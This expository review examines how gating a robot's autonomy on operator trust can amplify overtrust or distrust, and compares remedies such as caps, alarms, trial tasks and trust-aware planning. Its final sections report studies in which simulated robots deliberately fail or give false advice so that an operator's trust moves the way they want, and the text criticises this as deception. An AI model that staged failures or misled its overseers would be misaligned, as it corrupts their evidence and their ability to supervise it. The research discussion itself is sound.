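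Suppose the operator sees the robot succeed at 50% of tasks when it works alone, and at 90% when she drives and it only has to warn her about obstacles. After each task, her trust moves a tenth of the way towards the success rate for whichever mode is in use. A threshold gate set at 0.7 uses an estimate of her trust that is five tasks old, perhaps because she rates her trust only now and then.

With the robot in charge, the operator's trust falls from 0.95 to below 0.7 after eight tasks. The gate doesn't respond for another five tasks, and by then her trust is down to 0.61. Four tasks after she takes over, her trust is back above 0.7, but it reaches 0.79 before the gate returns control to the robot. From then on, the operator and the robot alternate every nine tasks indefinitely. The robot's capability stays the same throughout.

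Without the five-task delay, the same gate would still lag by one task because it acts only between tasks, so it would switch after almost every task while her trust stayed close to 0.7. With a proportional gate, trust and autonomy both settle at about 0.64 without noticeable swings, even with the five-task delay, if the success rate she sees falls evenly from 90% to 50% as autonomy rises from 0 to 1. Lee and See's remark is therefore a better warning about threshold gates with slow estimates of trust than about trust inertia in general.

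Lee and See emphasise feedback that mostly works in the opposite direction. Relying on a machine lets people see it work, which can increase their trust, and this feedback tends to push them towards fully automatic or fully manual control instead of making them alternate. The swings in the example also require the operator to see the robot do something well while she drives. Otherwise, her trust would have no reason to rise, and the gate would leave her driving by hand.

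## Does experience correct the error or lock it in?

An operator who trusts a robot too much or too little can correct her trust by watching the robot work. But when the robot's autonomy is gated on her trust, her current trust determines how much of its work she sees, so a mistaken level of trust can keep her from seeing the evidence that would correct it.

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a closed loop. People are unlikely to use a machine they distrust, and without using it they learn little about what it can do, so their trust is unlikely to grow. People may also check a machine less often when they trust it highly, and then their trust can keep growing even though the machine occasionally fails.

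The loop exists without a gate, but an operator who sets the autonomy level herself sometimes breaks out of it. She may let a robot she distrusts drive because she is busy or curious. Lee and See mention exploratory behaviour, in which people knowingly accept worse performance to find out how a machine behaves. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, cite an experiment in which people relied on a system although they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. Their model, fitted to data from 340 people, also indicates that comparing trust with self-confidence doesn't explain every choice. A gate that uses only trust doesn't allow these exceptions, so the robot's autonomy follows the simplest version of the loop exactly.

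### Why idle robots are hard to judge

The loop is strongest for machines that carry out actions. Lee and See distinguish these from machines that gather information, analyse it or select decisions. An operator who ignores a system that marks possible targets on a display can still judge it by comparing the marks with what she finds herself, but she can't judge a pump controller that is switched off. Lee and See suggest this may be one reason trust in the simulated pasteurisation plant did not fully recover when the automation became reliable again.

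While the operator drives the search robot, its victim detector can still draw boxes on the video, so she can see whether it finds the people she finds. If the display doesn't also show where the route planner would have gone, a gate that responds to low trust by returning the driving to her prevents her from seeing what the planner would do.

Small initial differences in trust can therefore have large effects. Suppose two operators trust the robot almost equally, but only the first trusts it enough to let it drive. She watches it work and her trust rises, while the second keeps driving by hand and her trust stays low or declines. Lee and See think this process could explain some of the large differences in trust between people, and why operators tend to settle on either fully automatic or fully manual control. They also note that people who expect a machine to be perfect may stop using it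 when they find it isn't.

### How long distrust lasts

A small change to the earlier model of trust shows how a gate slows recovery. Suppose the operator learns only from the share of each task that the robot does:

new trust = old trust + 0.1 × *a* × (*c* − old trust)

The robot has a capability of 0.9, but after a bad first impression the operator's trust is only 0.1. If a display let her learn from every task in full, her trust would reach 0.8 after 20 tasks. If she saw only what a proportional gate let the robot do, reaching 0.8 would take about 46 tasks. The robot does a tenth of the first task, so her trust rises by less than 0.01. Her trust rises fastest around the middle of the recovery, at about 0.02 per task.

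If the correct autonomy level is again equal to capability, the gate withholds about 23 tasks' worth of autonomy over the whole recovery, compared with 8 if she could learn from every task. The delay grows as initial trust falls. Trust that starts at 0.01 takes more than 70 tasks to reach 0.8, and trust that starts at exactly zero never reaches it. From any starting point above zero, a proportional gate slows the correction of distrust but doesn't prevent it.

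A threshold gate can prevent experience from correcting the error. Suppose operators start with a trust of 0.5 in the same robot, and the gate lets it drive only while trust is at least 0.45. After each task the robot does, trust moves a fifth of the way towards 1 if the robot succeeded, or towards 0 if it failed. One operator in ten sees it fail on the first task. Her trust drops to 0.40 and stays there, because the gate makes her drive by hand for the rest of the mission. About two more in a hundred lose the robot within the first six tasks, because they see two or three failures close together. An operator who is lucky enough to see a success first has a trust of 0.6 and will probably keep the robot for a long time.

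This distrust is permanent only if trust stays constant while the robot is idle. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, assume that a person's belief about a machine they aren't observing drifts back towards their initial belief. If trust closes a fiftieth of the remaining gap to its initial level with each task, it rises from 0.40 to 0.45 in 35 tasks, and the gate lets the robot drive again. An operator whose initial trust was below the threshold would still never see the robot drive.

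### The hot stove effect

Someone who burns a hand on a stove and never touches one again will not find out that most stoves are cold. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. They offered it as another explanation for why people and organisations seem averse to risk and resistant to change, which others had attributed to character or culture. People return to things they overestimate and discover the mistake, but they avoid things they underestimate, so those mistakes persist. The distrust trap is a special case in which the gate restricts the robot's autonomy when trust is low, so the operator doesn't get the experience that would correct the mistake.

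A proportional gate rarely stops use of the robot altogether, but Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains even if a low opinion only reduces how often someone tries an option. In his example, a learner draws two numbers from a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, she draws ten more, and otherwise only one more. The average of all her draws has an expected value of −0.14 and is negative 59% of the time. This happens because she follows a low start with fewer draws, so the first two count for more in the final average.

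The learner in this example takes averages, so the bias comes entirely from how much she samples. Denrell found something similar for ideal Bayesian learners, who allow for the size of their samples. Their beliefs are correct on average, but most of these learners underestimate an option they sample less after a bad start. He also proved the result for learners who use the same updating rule as the trust models here, which gives more weight to recent experience.

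The proof doesn't show that the bias is large, and for a proportional gate it may be tiny. Suppose 1,000 operators start with a correct trust of 0.8 in a robot with a capability of 0.8, and each task they observe moves their trust a fifth of the way towards 1 or 0. After one task, 800 of them have a trust of 0.84 and 200 have a trust of 0.64. If the first group then sees the robot do eight of the next ten tasks and the second group sees six, average trust ends at 0.797. A threshold gate set at 0.7 would stop the robot for the 200 and leave their trust at 0.64 permanently. Denrell notes that the bias disappears as samples accumulate, but they can't accumulate once the gate has stopped the robot. The hot stove effect is therefore a serious objection to threshold gates but a weak one to proportional gates, except when trust is close to zero.

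### How overtrust can sustain itself

Denrell's result also works in reverse. People who sample an option less when they think well of it tend to overestimate it. An operator who stops watching a robot she trusts is in a similar position, and she may make the further mistake of assuming that whatever she didn't see went well.

Suppose her chance of noticing a failure is 1 − *ka*, so that she notices fewer failures as the robot takes over more of the work. If she counts unnoticed failures as successes, the robot appears to succeed at this rate:

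apparent success rate = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *k* × *a*

The operator's trust moves towards the robot's apparent success rate. With a capability of 0.6 and a *k* of 0.8, it settles at 0.76 if the autonomy level stays at 0.5. Under a proportional gate, more trust brings more autonomy, which hides more failures and raises trust again, until it settles at 0.88. Her trust rises to this level even if it starts at exactly 0.6, the robot's true capability. The effect is greatest for the least capable robots.

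| Capability | Trust with autonomy fixed at 0.5 | Trust with a proportional gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Capability varies by 0.6 in this table, but trust under the gate varies by only 0.3, so the gate also worsens resolution.

These numbers depend on several assumptions. The gap between the two columns comes from one of them, that the operator's attention depends on the robot's autonomy. If her attention depends on her trust instead, as in the earlier formula for missed failures, her trust in the middle robot settles at 0.88 with or without a gate. The gate then doesn't inflate her trust, but it still sets the robot's autonomy to match it, at 0.88.

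The model also assumes that the operator never learns about hidden failures. If the operator later learns about half of them, perhaps because a second team finds a victim in a room the robot had cleared, trust under the gate settles at 0.71. If *k* is close to zero, as it may be for an operator with nothing else to do, trust returns to 0.6.

The model also gives successes and failures equal weight, whereas Yang and colleagues found that one failure lowered trust about as much as three successes raised it. If each failure the operator notices moves trust three times as far as a success does, trust under the gate settles at 0.52, slightly below the robot's capability. An operator who reacts strongly to failures could therefore trust the robot too little even if she misses most of them. The model shows that a gate can sustain overtrust, but not that overtrust will be the usual outcome.

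An operator under a proportional gate gets the least evidence when her trust is very low or very high, whatever she assumes about the failures she misses. The robot does a share *T* of the tasks, and she watches a fraction 1 − 0.8*T* of those. She therefore watches it do about 17 tasks in 100 at a trust of 0.2, about 31 at 0.6, and 20 at 1.0.

### Published models of the loop

Gao and Lee compared their model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice pasteuriser over three days, with faults sometimes in the automation and sometimes in the manual controls. In the model, an operator's trust depends on beliefs about the automation's capability, and self-confidence depends on beliefs about the operator's own. The operator switches between automatic and manual control only when the difference between trust and self-confidence passes a threshold. The model accounted for 74% to 79%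 of the variation in how people used the automation.

Participants nearly always stayed in one mode for an entire four-minute trial. The model reproduced this with a moderate threshold of 0.27. Without a threshold, the simulated operators kept switching back and forth, and with a threshold of 0.7 they never changed their first choice. Neither extreme matched the participants, who did switch modes between trials. More of them moved to manual control as faults in the automation grew.

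This is evidence against permanent lock-in, but the experiment's design made lock-in unlikely. Every trial began in automatic mode, so even an operator who distrusted the automation saw it work again every few minutes. Gao and Lee therefore treated its capability as always observable. A threshold gate would not give a distrusted robot these regular trials.

People in this experiment saw how well they controlled the plant only if they took over. An initial bias towards manual control therefore had little effect in the simulations, while a strong bias towards automation had a large one. Similarly, a trust gate that keeps the robot driving could prevent the search operator from ever finding out that she would drive better herself.

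Errors of trust tend to shrink in the loop described by Gao, Clare and colleagues (2013) in *Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust*. They started from a simulated search-and-rescue experiment in which pairs of operators supervised 24 robots and tried to mark 34 victims in 25 minutes. The robots searched by themselves, but operators could take over any of them. Each pair did three trials and spent more time driving robots by hand in the later ones. Many operators complained afterwards that the path planner sent robots back to places they had already searched and left other places unexplored.

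Teams found the fewest victims in the trials with the fewest takeovers. Trials with the most takeovers did no better than those with a moderate number, and their operators felt more time pressure. In the model, an operator with high trust intervenes less. The team then finds victims more slowly than she expects, so her trust falls and she intervenes more.

But the correction is slow. To match the three groups, Gao and colleagues set initial trust at 95% for the operators who intervened least, 60% for the middle group and 15% for those who intervened most. They gave these groups time constants of 90, 60 and 30 minutes respectively, so the group with the most overtrust would correct it most slowly. In a 25-minute trial, a time constant of 90 minutes closes only about a quarter of the gap between trust and perceived capability.

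The model reproduced the final number of victims to within 2.3% for each group, but it was less accurate in predicting how often people intervened. Gao and colleagues chose the trust values to fit people's behaviour, not from ratings of trust, so the fit is weak evidence that trust itself behaved this way. They also assume that operators can see the automation's capability on their screens. The simulated operator judges that capability by how fast the whole team finds victims, compared with a fixed expectation. She therefore credits the automation with victims found through her own driving, and loses trust in it when few victims are left to find.

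*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000), by Farrell and Lewandowsky, simulates the operator as a connectionist network, which learns by changing the strength of the links between simple units. The model reproduces the decline in monitoring that often follows automation, and the improvement when the operator gets control back from time to time. A trust gate is badly suited to providing that improvement, because it returns control when trust falls, and a complacent operator's trust may not fall.

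### Does autonomy itself build trust?

If trust grows through use, people should trust a robot more after it has had more autonomy. The 24 participants in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* did, but they also followed the path more accurately when the robot had more autonomy, which may explain their higher trust. Their average tracking error was 2.16 centimetres at an autonomy level of 0.2 and 0.83 centimetres at 0.8, and larger errors were associated with lower trust (a correlation of −0.56 across both levels).

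The robot's commands always followed the correct path at both levels, but people trusted the same controller less when they did most of the steering, perhaps because they partly blamed it for errors that were mostly theirs. A proportional gate could turn that mistake into lasting disuse, since low trust would keep the operator doing most of the steering and the errors would continue.

Nobody in this study used a faulty robot, so the higher trust was deserved. The study supports the idea that experience of autonomy can correct distrust, but it doesn't establish that autonomy builds trust in a robot that performs badly.

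### How well people learn from feedback

People can correct their trust quickly when feedback is good. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the only useful clue was the AI's confidence. For some people the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and for others high confidence meant it was probably wrong.

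| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to allow for overconfidence and underconfidence within 50 trials, which took most of them less than ten minutes. Reversed confidence was harder to learn, and 44% of participants in that group failed, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. According to a model that Li and Steyvers fitted to the data, those who failed ended up giving the AI's confidence almost no weight.

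These were favourable conditions. The AI's behaviour did not change, and its confidence was so informative that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of its answers correctly. Participants also learned whether the AI was right even when they had judged it to be wrong, whereas an operator who takes the joypad doesn't find out how the robot would have driven.

People learned more slowly in an experiment with several tasks. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each of ten trials per task, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw both the AI's answer and the correct one regardless of their choice. Their beliefs about the AI's accuracy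 moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implies they should have.

People also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Someone whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. An operator who finished on the stairs believing that the robot succeeds 30% of the time might start in the corridor with a belief about 20 points lower than if she had finished at 90%. That could keep her below a threshold before she has seen the robot drive in the corridor. Biswas and colleagues found that people's decisions to use the AI depended mainly on these beliefs.

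Responses varied greatly around the average. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis of the same data, found that 67.3% of belief reports did not change after feedback and another 9% changed by less than five points. The reports that did change moved nearly as far as Bayes' rule would suggest. Some participants never changed a report in all 30 trials, although their feedback was as far from their beliefs as other participants' feedback was from theirs. Their average error was about 30 points at both the start and the end of a task, while the other participants' average error fell from about 31 to 21.

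A person's report can stay the same even if the belief behind it has changed. Biswas and colleagues point out that people may round their answers, or not bother to move a slider for a small change. They also looked at reliance only briefly, so the reanalysis doesn't show that feedback failed to change what people did. But if a gate uses the operator's own trust rating and she leaves the slider at 80, the robot keeps its autonomy whether she learned nothing or didn't report what she learned.

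### When experience corrects trust

Experience is most likely to correct a wrong level of trust when the operator can see the robot's failures. In the overtrust model, an operator who notices every failure ends up with the right level of trust, even under a proportional gate. But if the robot crosses a room smoothly and overlooks a victim, the video may show no sign of the failure.

Feedback also has to be prompt. Participants in the dot experiment learned the truth after every judgement. A rescue team might learn hours later that the robot had missed someone. By then the operator might have sent it into a dozen more rooms, and she may no longer connect the failure with what she saw on the screen. It would then take more tasks for her trust to adjust.

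Finally, experience can correct miscalibrated trust only if someone keeps trying the robot. The pasteuriser experiment ensured this by starting each trial in automatic mode. A trust gate keeps trusted robots in use, so correcting overtrust depends mainly on whether operators notice failures and how soon. A distrusted robot gets few trials under a proportional gate and none under a threshold gate, even if the operator would have watched it closely.

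Even then, people may be slow to correct themselves, as many participants in the multi-task experiment seemed to be.

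## Can a controller use trust without amplifying its errors?

A controller can use an operator's trust without copying its errors if it has other information to check that trust against. The smallest change to the gate is an upper limit on autonomy. Other designs warn the operator, occasionally override the gate, or plan the robot's actions based on how they will affect her trust.

### Capping autonomy at estimated capability

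The cap sets the autonomy level to the operator's trust or the controller's estimate of the robot's capability, whichever is lower:

*a* = min(*T*, estimated *c*)

Capping autonomy at the robot's estimated capability limits misuse. In the cluttered room, where capability is 0.6 and the operator's trust is 0.9, a correct estimate lowers autonomy from 0.9 to 0.6. The cap does not reduce disuse, because it can only lower autonomy. In the clear corridor, where capability is 0.95 and trust is 0.3, autonomy stays at 0.3 with or without the cap.

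The cap doesn't eliminate the loss from overtrust either, if trusting operators watch less. In the earlier calculation with missed failures, it would cut the loss in the cluttered room only from 7.9 to 4.6 successes in 100, because the operator still watches too little.

The capability estimate might come from trials, recent performance or the robot's self-assessment, and any of these can be wrong. An estimate that is too high loosens the cap, but autonomy never rises above what the plain gate would give. With an estimate of 0.8 in the cluttered room, the autonomy level is 0.8, compared with 0.9 under the plain gate. An estimate that is too low creates disuse where there was none. If the operator rightly trusts the robot at 0.95 but the controller estimates its capability at 0.5, the autonomy level is 0.5.

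Random errors also lower autonomy on average, because the cap sets it to the lower of trust and the capability estimate. If capability is 0.7, trust and the estimate might each be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, independently and with equal probability. Autonomy is then 0.8 only when both are too high, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0.6 otherwise, so it averages 0.65.

How much the cap helps depends on whether the two errors are independent. If trust and the estimate are each too high on one task in five, for unrelated reasons, both are too high on only one task in 25. But a robot's smooth movement may raise both the operator's trust and the software's estimate even when the robot is searching the wrong room. If the estimate is too high on the same tasks as trust, the cap prevents very little.

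The chatbot testbed *CRiDiT* shows how an estimate can fail before the work starts. The chatbot's initial score of 0.925 came from the underlying language model's result on a broad knowledge test. Participants' initial trust averaged 0.658 and never exceeded 0.746, so a cap of 0.925 would not have restrained any of them, however badly the chatbot went on to do on their legal or financial task. The designers now recommend starting from evidence about the same kind of task, or making no judgment until there is some.

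### Warnings and extra information

A controller can also subtract one estimate from the other and treat the difference as an alarm:

gap = estimated trust − estimated capability

If the gap is above a threshold, the operator probably trusts the robot too much, and if it is equally far below zero, too little. Unlike the cap, an alarm can address distrust, but it only works if the operator takes notice.

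Fifteen people tried such an alarm in *CRiDiT* while a chatbot helped them with hiring, financial or legal tasks. The system estimated their trust mainly from whether they accepted each answer, and partly from ratings. A hidden observer supplied the evidence for the chatbot's score and sometimes planted a flaw in an answer. The thresholds were between 0.06 and 0.08. When the system flagged overtrust, it warned people to check the output carefully, and when it flagged distrust, it told them that the system generally performs well. The observer could also tell the chatbot to correct an answer or explain it further.

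When a warning appeared without any instruction to the chatbot, estimated trust stayed the same on 21 of 26 overtrust steps. Warnings paired with an instruction changed trust more often, but not reliably in the right direction. Across all steps with both, estimated trust rose on 14, fell on 5 and stayed the same on 2.

Corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases of overtrust where the observer used them, but by raising the chatbot's score. The person's trust went up in three of the six. This is a good result for a chatbot that can rewrite its answer, but a search robot halfway up a staircase can't become more capable to match its operator's trust. Additional explanations, which left the chatbot's score unchanged, narrowed the gap in only one of four cases. These numbers are very small, and the observer chose when to step in, so the results are suggestive at best.

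The alarm would also have gone off too often to be useful, at about seven steps in ten with the intended thresholds. The legal tasks had the strictest threshold, because the stakes were higher, but the lowest rate of alarms.

Measurement error alone could cause alarms at such a rate. The typical error of Xu's trust model was 0.16. If errors of that size follow a bell curve, a threshold of 0.07 sets off a false alarm in about two of every three checks for an operator whose trust is exactly right, even with a perfect estimate of capability. Raising the threshold to 0.32 cuts false alarms to about one check in twenty, but the alarm then misses the overtrust of 0.3 in the cluttered room more than half the time.

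Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada got a better result by watching what people did. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020), 116 people inspected roads for potholes with a simulated drone, either by hand or with an automatic inspection whose reliability varied with the weather. If someone relies on the automation when they would do better by hand, the method counts this as overtrust and shows them a cue. Simple cues significantly improved calibration during overtrust. The method needs estimates of both the person's skill and the machine's, but comparing them shows which should do the task. It also shows cues only when a choice looks mistaken, which may be why people paid more attention to them than to *CRiDiT*'s almost constant warnings.

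*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) proposes an indicator that works case by case, so it could help an operator whose trust has poor resolution. The indicator learns from past decisions to predict the best answer, given the details of a case and the opinions of the person and the AI. It then flags any opinion that differs from its prediction. On three existing datasets, following the indicator would have increased people's rewards by 10% to 38%. Nobody used it while making decisions, so these gains depend on the untested assumption that people would follow it.

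A controller can give people something to check instead of telling them to be careful. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) had people search simulated buildings with a robot that recommended light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but meeting gunmen in light armour added another 20. Half the buildings contained gunmen, and the robot was right 70% of the time. Someone who always followed its recommendations of light armour would therefore average 9 seconds in the buildings where it made them (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23), so trusting the robot fully was worse than ignoring it and wearing heavy armour everywhere.

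The controller estimated people's trust from whether they followed the robot's advice, and their workload from how long they took to respond. When trust was probably high and the robot recommended light armour, the controller tended to add a danger reading to the recommendation, either alone or with seven thermal images from inside the building. It therefore responded to high trust by giving the operator more evidence about the robot, whereas a trust gate mostly gives the robot more freedom.

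In tests with 197 people, always showing all the information led to the best decisions and the slowest responses. The adaptive versions fell between constant high and constant low information on both measures, so they are a compromise for operators who are short of time. An operator who has time to look at every image should get them all.

### Keeping the evidence coming

Warnings and thermal images are of little use to an operator if the gate keeps the robot from ever working. A controller can address this by occasionally giving a distrusted robot a task where failure would do little harm.

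One such trial may be enough for a threshold gate. In the earlier example, one early failure left an operator's trust at 0.40, just below the threshold of 0.45. A single success would raise it to 0.52 and reopen the gate, and the robot, with a capability of 0.9, would succeed on its first trial nine times in ten. A robot with a capability of 0.3 would also reopen the gate three times in ten, but its next failure would lower her trust to 0.42 and close the gate again.

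Trials make less difference with a proportional gate unless distrust is extreme. If the controller never lets autonomy fall below 0.3, an operator whose trust starts at 0.1 needs about 40 tasks to reach a trust of 0.8, instead of 46. If her trust starts at 0.01, she needs about 44 tasks instead of more than 70.

A trial also has to show the operator something she doesn't already believe. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) models trust as either high or low in 33 people who supervised a simulated robot arm as it collected objects from grocery shelves. It estimates that success with an easy object never restored low trust, whereas success with a hard one restored it 64% of the time, with an uncertainty of 27 percentage points. A trial in an empty corridor might therefore not restore the trust of an operator who doubts the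 robot can climb stairs. A difficult but harmless task would be better, such as climbing a rubble-covered staircase in a building the team has already cleared.

An operator who trusts the robot too much can instead benefit from taking a task back for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), using three 30-minute sessions in a flight simulation much like the one in the complacency experiment. In the middle of the second session, some people took over the automated monitoring task for 10 minutes, and then the automation resumed. Before this, all groups had caught few of the automation's failures. Afterwards, people who had done the task by hand caught significantly more failures than those whose automation had run without interruption.

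In one version everyone got the manual period, and in another only people who had been missing too many failures got it. Both versions improved detection. Since the experiment didn't measure trust, the manual period is best seen as a way to reduce inattention, the *k* of the earlier formulas. A fixed timetable reaches even an operator whose trust never falls. Scheduling the period by performance wastes less of her time, but the controller has to know about failures that she missed. During a real search, designers might have to plant harmless test failures to see whether she catches them.

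### Planning around trust

Besides correcting for trust or interrupting its effects, a robot can choose its actions partly for how they will change trust. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues do this with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard method of planning when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. The controller keeps probabilities for each level and updates them after every action. It then picks the action with the best expected total reward over the rest of the task, allowing for how that action will change trust and how trust will change what the person does.

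In their experiment, a robot arm cleared three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the arm reached for something, the person could let it continue or stop it and pick up the object themselves. The human-robot team scored as follows.

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

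Chen and colleagues learned the model from 222 people who did the task online. In it, people weigh what they stand to gain and lose:

chance of letting the robot continue = σ[*b* × reward for success + (1 − *b*) × reward for failure]

The S-shaped function σ is the same as before, and *b* is the person's belief that the robot will succeed with that object, which depends on their trust. Someone with a belief of 0.6 lets the robot take a bottle 65% of the time but the glass only 14% of the time. At a belief of 0.9, they let it take the glass 86% of the time.

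The best plan for a reliable robot is therefore to move the bottles first and leave the glass until last, when trust has risen. Chen and colleagues compared this plan with one that ignored changes in trust and moved the glass first. The trust-aware robot scored significantly higher, both with 201 people online (p = 0.006) and with 20 people who worked beside a real arm (p = 0.004). With the real arm, people stopped the trust-aware robot from taking the glass 71% less often and never stopped it from taking the can. Trust grew similarly under both plans, so the gain came from leaving the risky objects until trust was higher.

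The robot never failed in these tests, so every intervention was a mistake and more trust was always better. The tests are good evidence that planning can reduce disuse. Chen and colleagues studied overtrust in simulations where the robot had a 0.9 chance of failing with the glass. The best plan in that case was to start with the glass, because trust was still low and the person was likely to step in.

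When the robot could also fail on purpose, its plan changed again. It tried the can first to test the simulated person's trust. If the person let it continue, their trust was probably high, so the robot deliberately failed with the bottles to make the person more likely to take over when it reached for the glass.

The rewards explain why this can help. When the person lets the robot attempt the glass, the average loss is 7.8 points. Chen and colleagues had lowered the reward for each bottle from 1 point to 0.3, so failing with all three bottles loses 0.9 points. That is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a takeover at the glass by about 12 percentage points. At the original reward, the chance would have to rise by 38 percentage points.

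Over 10,000 simulated runs each, the plan that maximised reward averaged −1.33 points and a plan that maximised trust averaged −1.67. The difference is small relative to the spread of the scores, and no one has tested the deliberate failures with people. The result is still a useful counterexample for designers who treat higher trust as the goal, because the team did worse on average under the trust-maximising plan even though the robot had a perfect model of the person.

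### When should a robot ask for help?

A robot that expects to fail can also ask its supervisor to take over. The robot arm in the grocery experiment could do this. The team scored 3 points if it collected an object by itself, lost 4 if it failed, and scored 1 if it asked for help and nothing if the supervisor interrupted it. An attempt is therefore worth, on average:

value of an attempt = *p* × [3*c* − 4(1 − *c*)]

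Here *p* is the chance that the supervisor lets the robot carry on. For hard objects, the robot's capability was 0.75, and Mangalindan and colleagues estimated *p* at 0.94 when trust was high and 0.43 when it was low. An attempt was worth about 1.18 points with high trust and 0.54 with low trust, while asking was worth 1 point.

In the plan they computed, the robot attempts every easy object. It attempts a hard one only if the probability that trust is high exceeds 0.73, and otherwise asks for help. This is a threshold trust gate, but it also takes the robot's capability into account. By the formula above, if that capability were below about 0.71, an attempt would be worth less than 1 point even with a supervisor who never interrupted. The robot should then ask for help however much she trusts it, so overtrust can't lead to misuse as long as the controller knows the robot's capability. Distrust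 still leads to some disuse, but at a capability of 0.75 the loss is at most a quarter of a point per object.

Eighteen people worked with this robot and with one that never asked for help. The median score was 84 with this robot and 69 with the other (p < 0.001), and people also reported trusting this robot more. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the trust-based plan. The researchers estimated that always attempting the hard objects was worth 1.02 points per object, almost the same as always asking, but they didn't test a robot that always asked. Some of the benefit may have come just from asking more often.

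The plan also still gives a distrusted robot few chances to show what it can do. Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that asking for help can repair trust because it makes the robot look cautious. They estimate that a request restores low trust 13% of the time, with an uncertainty of 17 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero. Their other estimates imply that attempting a hard object would restore trust about 29% of the time, even allowing for interruptions and failures.

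A follow-up, *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024), gave supervisors a second task, keeping a cursor on a moving ball. People who were more engaged in this task interrupted the robot less, so under the new plan, the robot needs less trust to attempt a hard object when the supervisor is more engaged. The plan's median score was 65.75, compared with 57 for a robot that never asked for help, but only five people took part.

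The plan makes sense when most interruptions are mistakes, as they were with a robot that succeeded with three in four hard objects. But it also gives the robot the most autonomy when its supervisor is least likely to catch a failure. If the estimate of the robot's capability were too high, the plan would combine more autonomy with less monitoring, the same combination that causes missed failures to accumulate under a proportional gate.

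### Managing the operator's attitude

A planner that models how trust affects behaviour may use distrust to its advantage. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that scouts 15 sites and recommends whether its human partner should wear protective gear. The partner follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust. A partner who doesn't follow it uses their own judgement in one version of the model and does the opposite of what the robot recommends in the other.

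When a person responds to distrust by doing the opposite of what the robot recommends, the robot can sometimes get better results by giving bad advice. If the person follows the robot's advice 20% of the time (a trust of 0.2) and the robot is right 90% of the time, honest advice leads to the right choice only 26% of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). Recommending the opposite of what the robot has found leads to the right choice 74% of the time. Bad advice also lowers trust further, which makes the next piece of bad advice more effective. In simulations that started with a trust of 0.33 and an accurate robot, the best plan lowered trust to 0.22.

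Guo and colleagues call this manipulation, and they reduced it by giving the robot a bonus whenever its advice proved correct. With the bonus, trust ended at 0.35, and the mission's combined penalty for time and injuries rose from 768 to 833. When trust started at 0.67, the bonus barely raised the penalty. But the bonus shrinks from about 30 points at the first site to almost zero at the last, so the robot goes back to giving dishonest advice there if trust is low.

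The study had no human participants, and the only evidence of reverse psychology that Guo and colleagues cite comes from interactions between people. The robot did not manipulate its partner when it assumed that a distrustful partner would use their own judgement. When it wrongly assumed that a distrustful partner would do the opposite of what it recommended, the mission cost was 809 instead of 711. A controller that manipulates people based on a mistaken theory of their behaviour is therefore dishonest and also performs worse.

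Everything a robot does in front of its operator affects her trust, so a rule against robots managing their operators' attitudes would, taken literally, forbid too much. A robot that moves the bottles before the glass is only showing her true evidence in a helpful order. The same is true of the explanations in Li and Zhang's study, provided they are accurate.

The objection is much stronger against deliberate failure and false advice, because these give the operator false evidence. A person who watches the arm drop three bottles may rightly take over when it reaches for the glass, but she has also wrongly learned that it can't handle bottles. Her trust has fallen for everything, when it should have fallen only for the glass. The method also depends on her not finding out that the failures are deliberate. Chen and colleagues assume that people don't expect the robot to deceive them, and an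 operator who knows that some failures are staged can't learn much from any of them.

Their defence is that plain warnings may not work, since people can ignore warnings about a machine that has long worked well for them. The *CRiDiT* results give this some support. But a robot that stops in front of the glass and asks for help doesn't need to change the operator's mind, because it leaves the glass for her to pick up.
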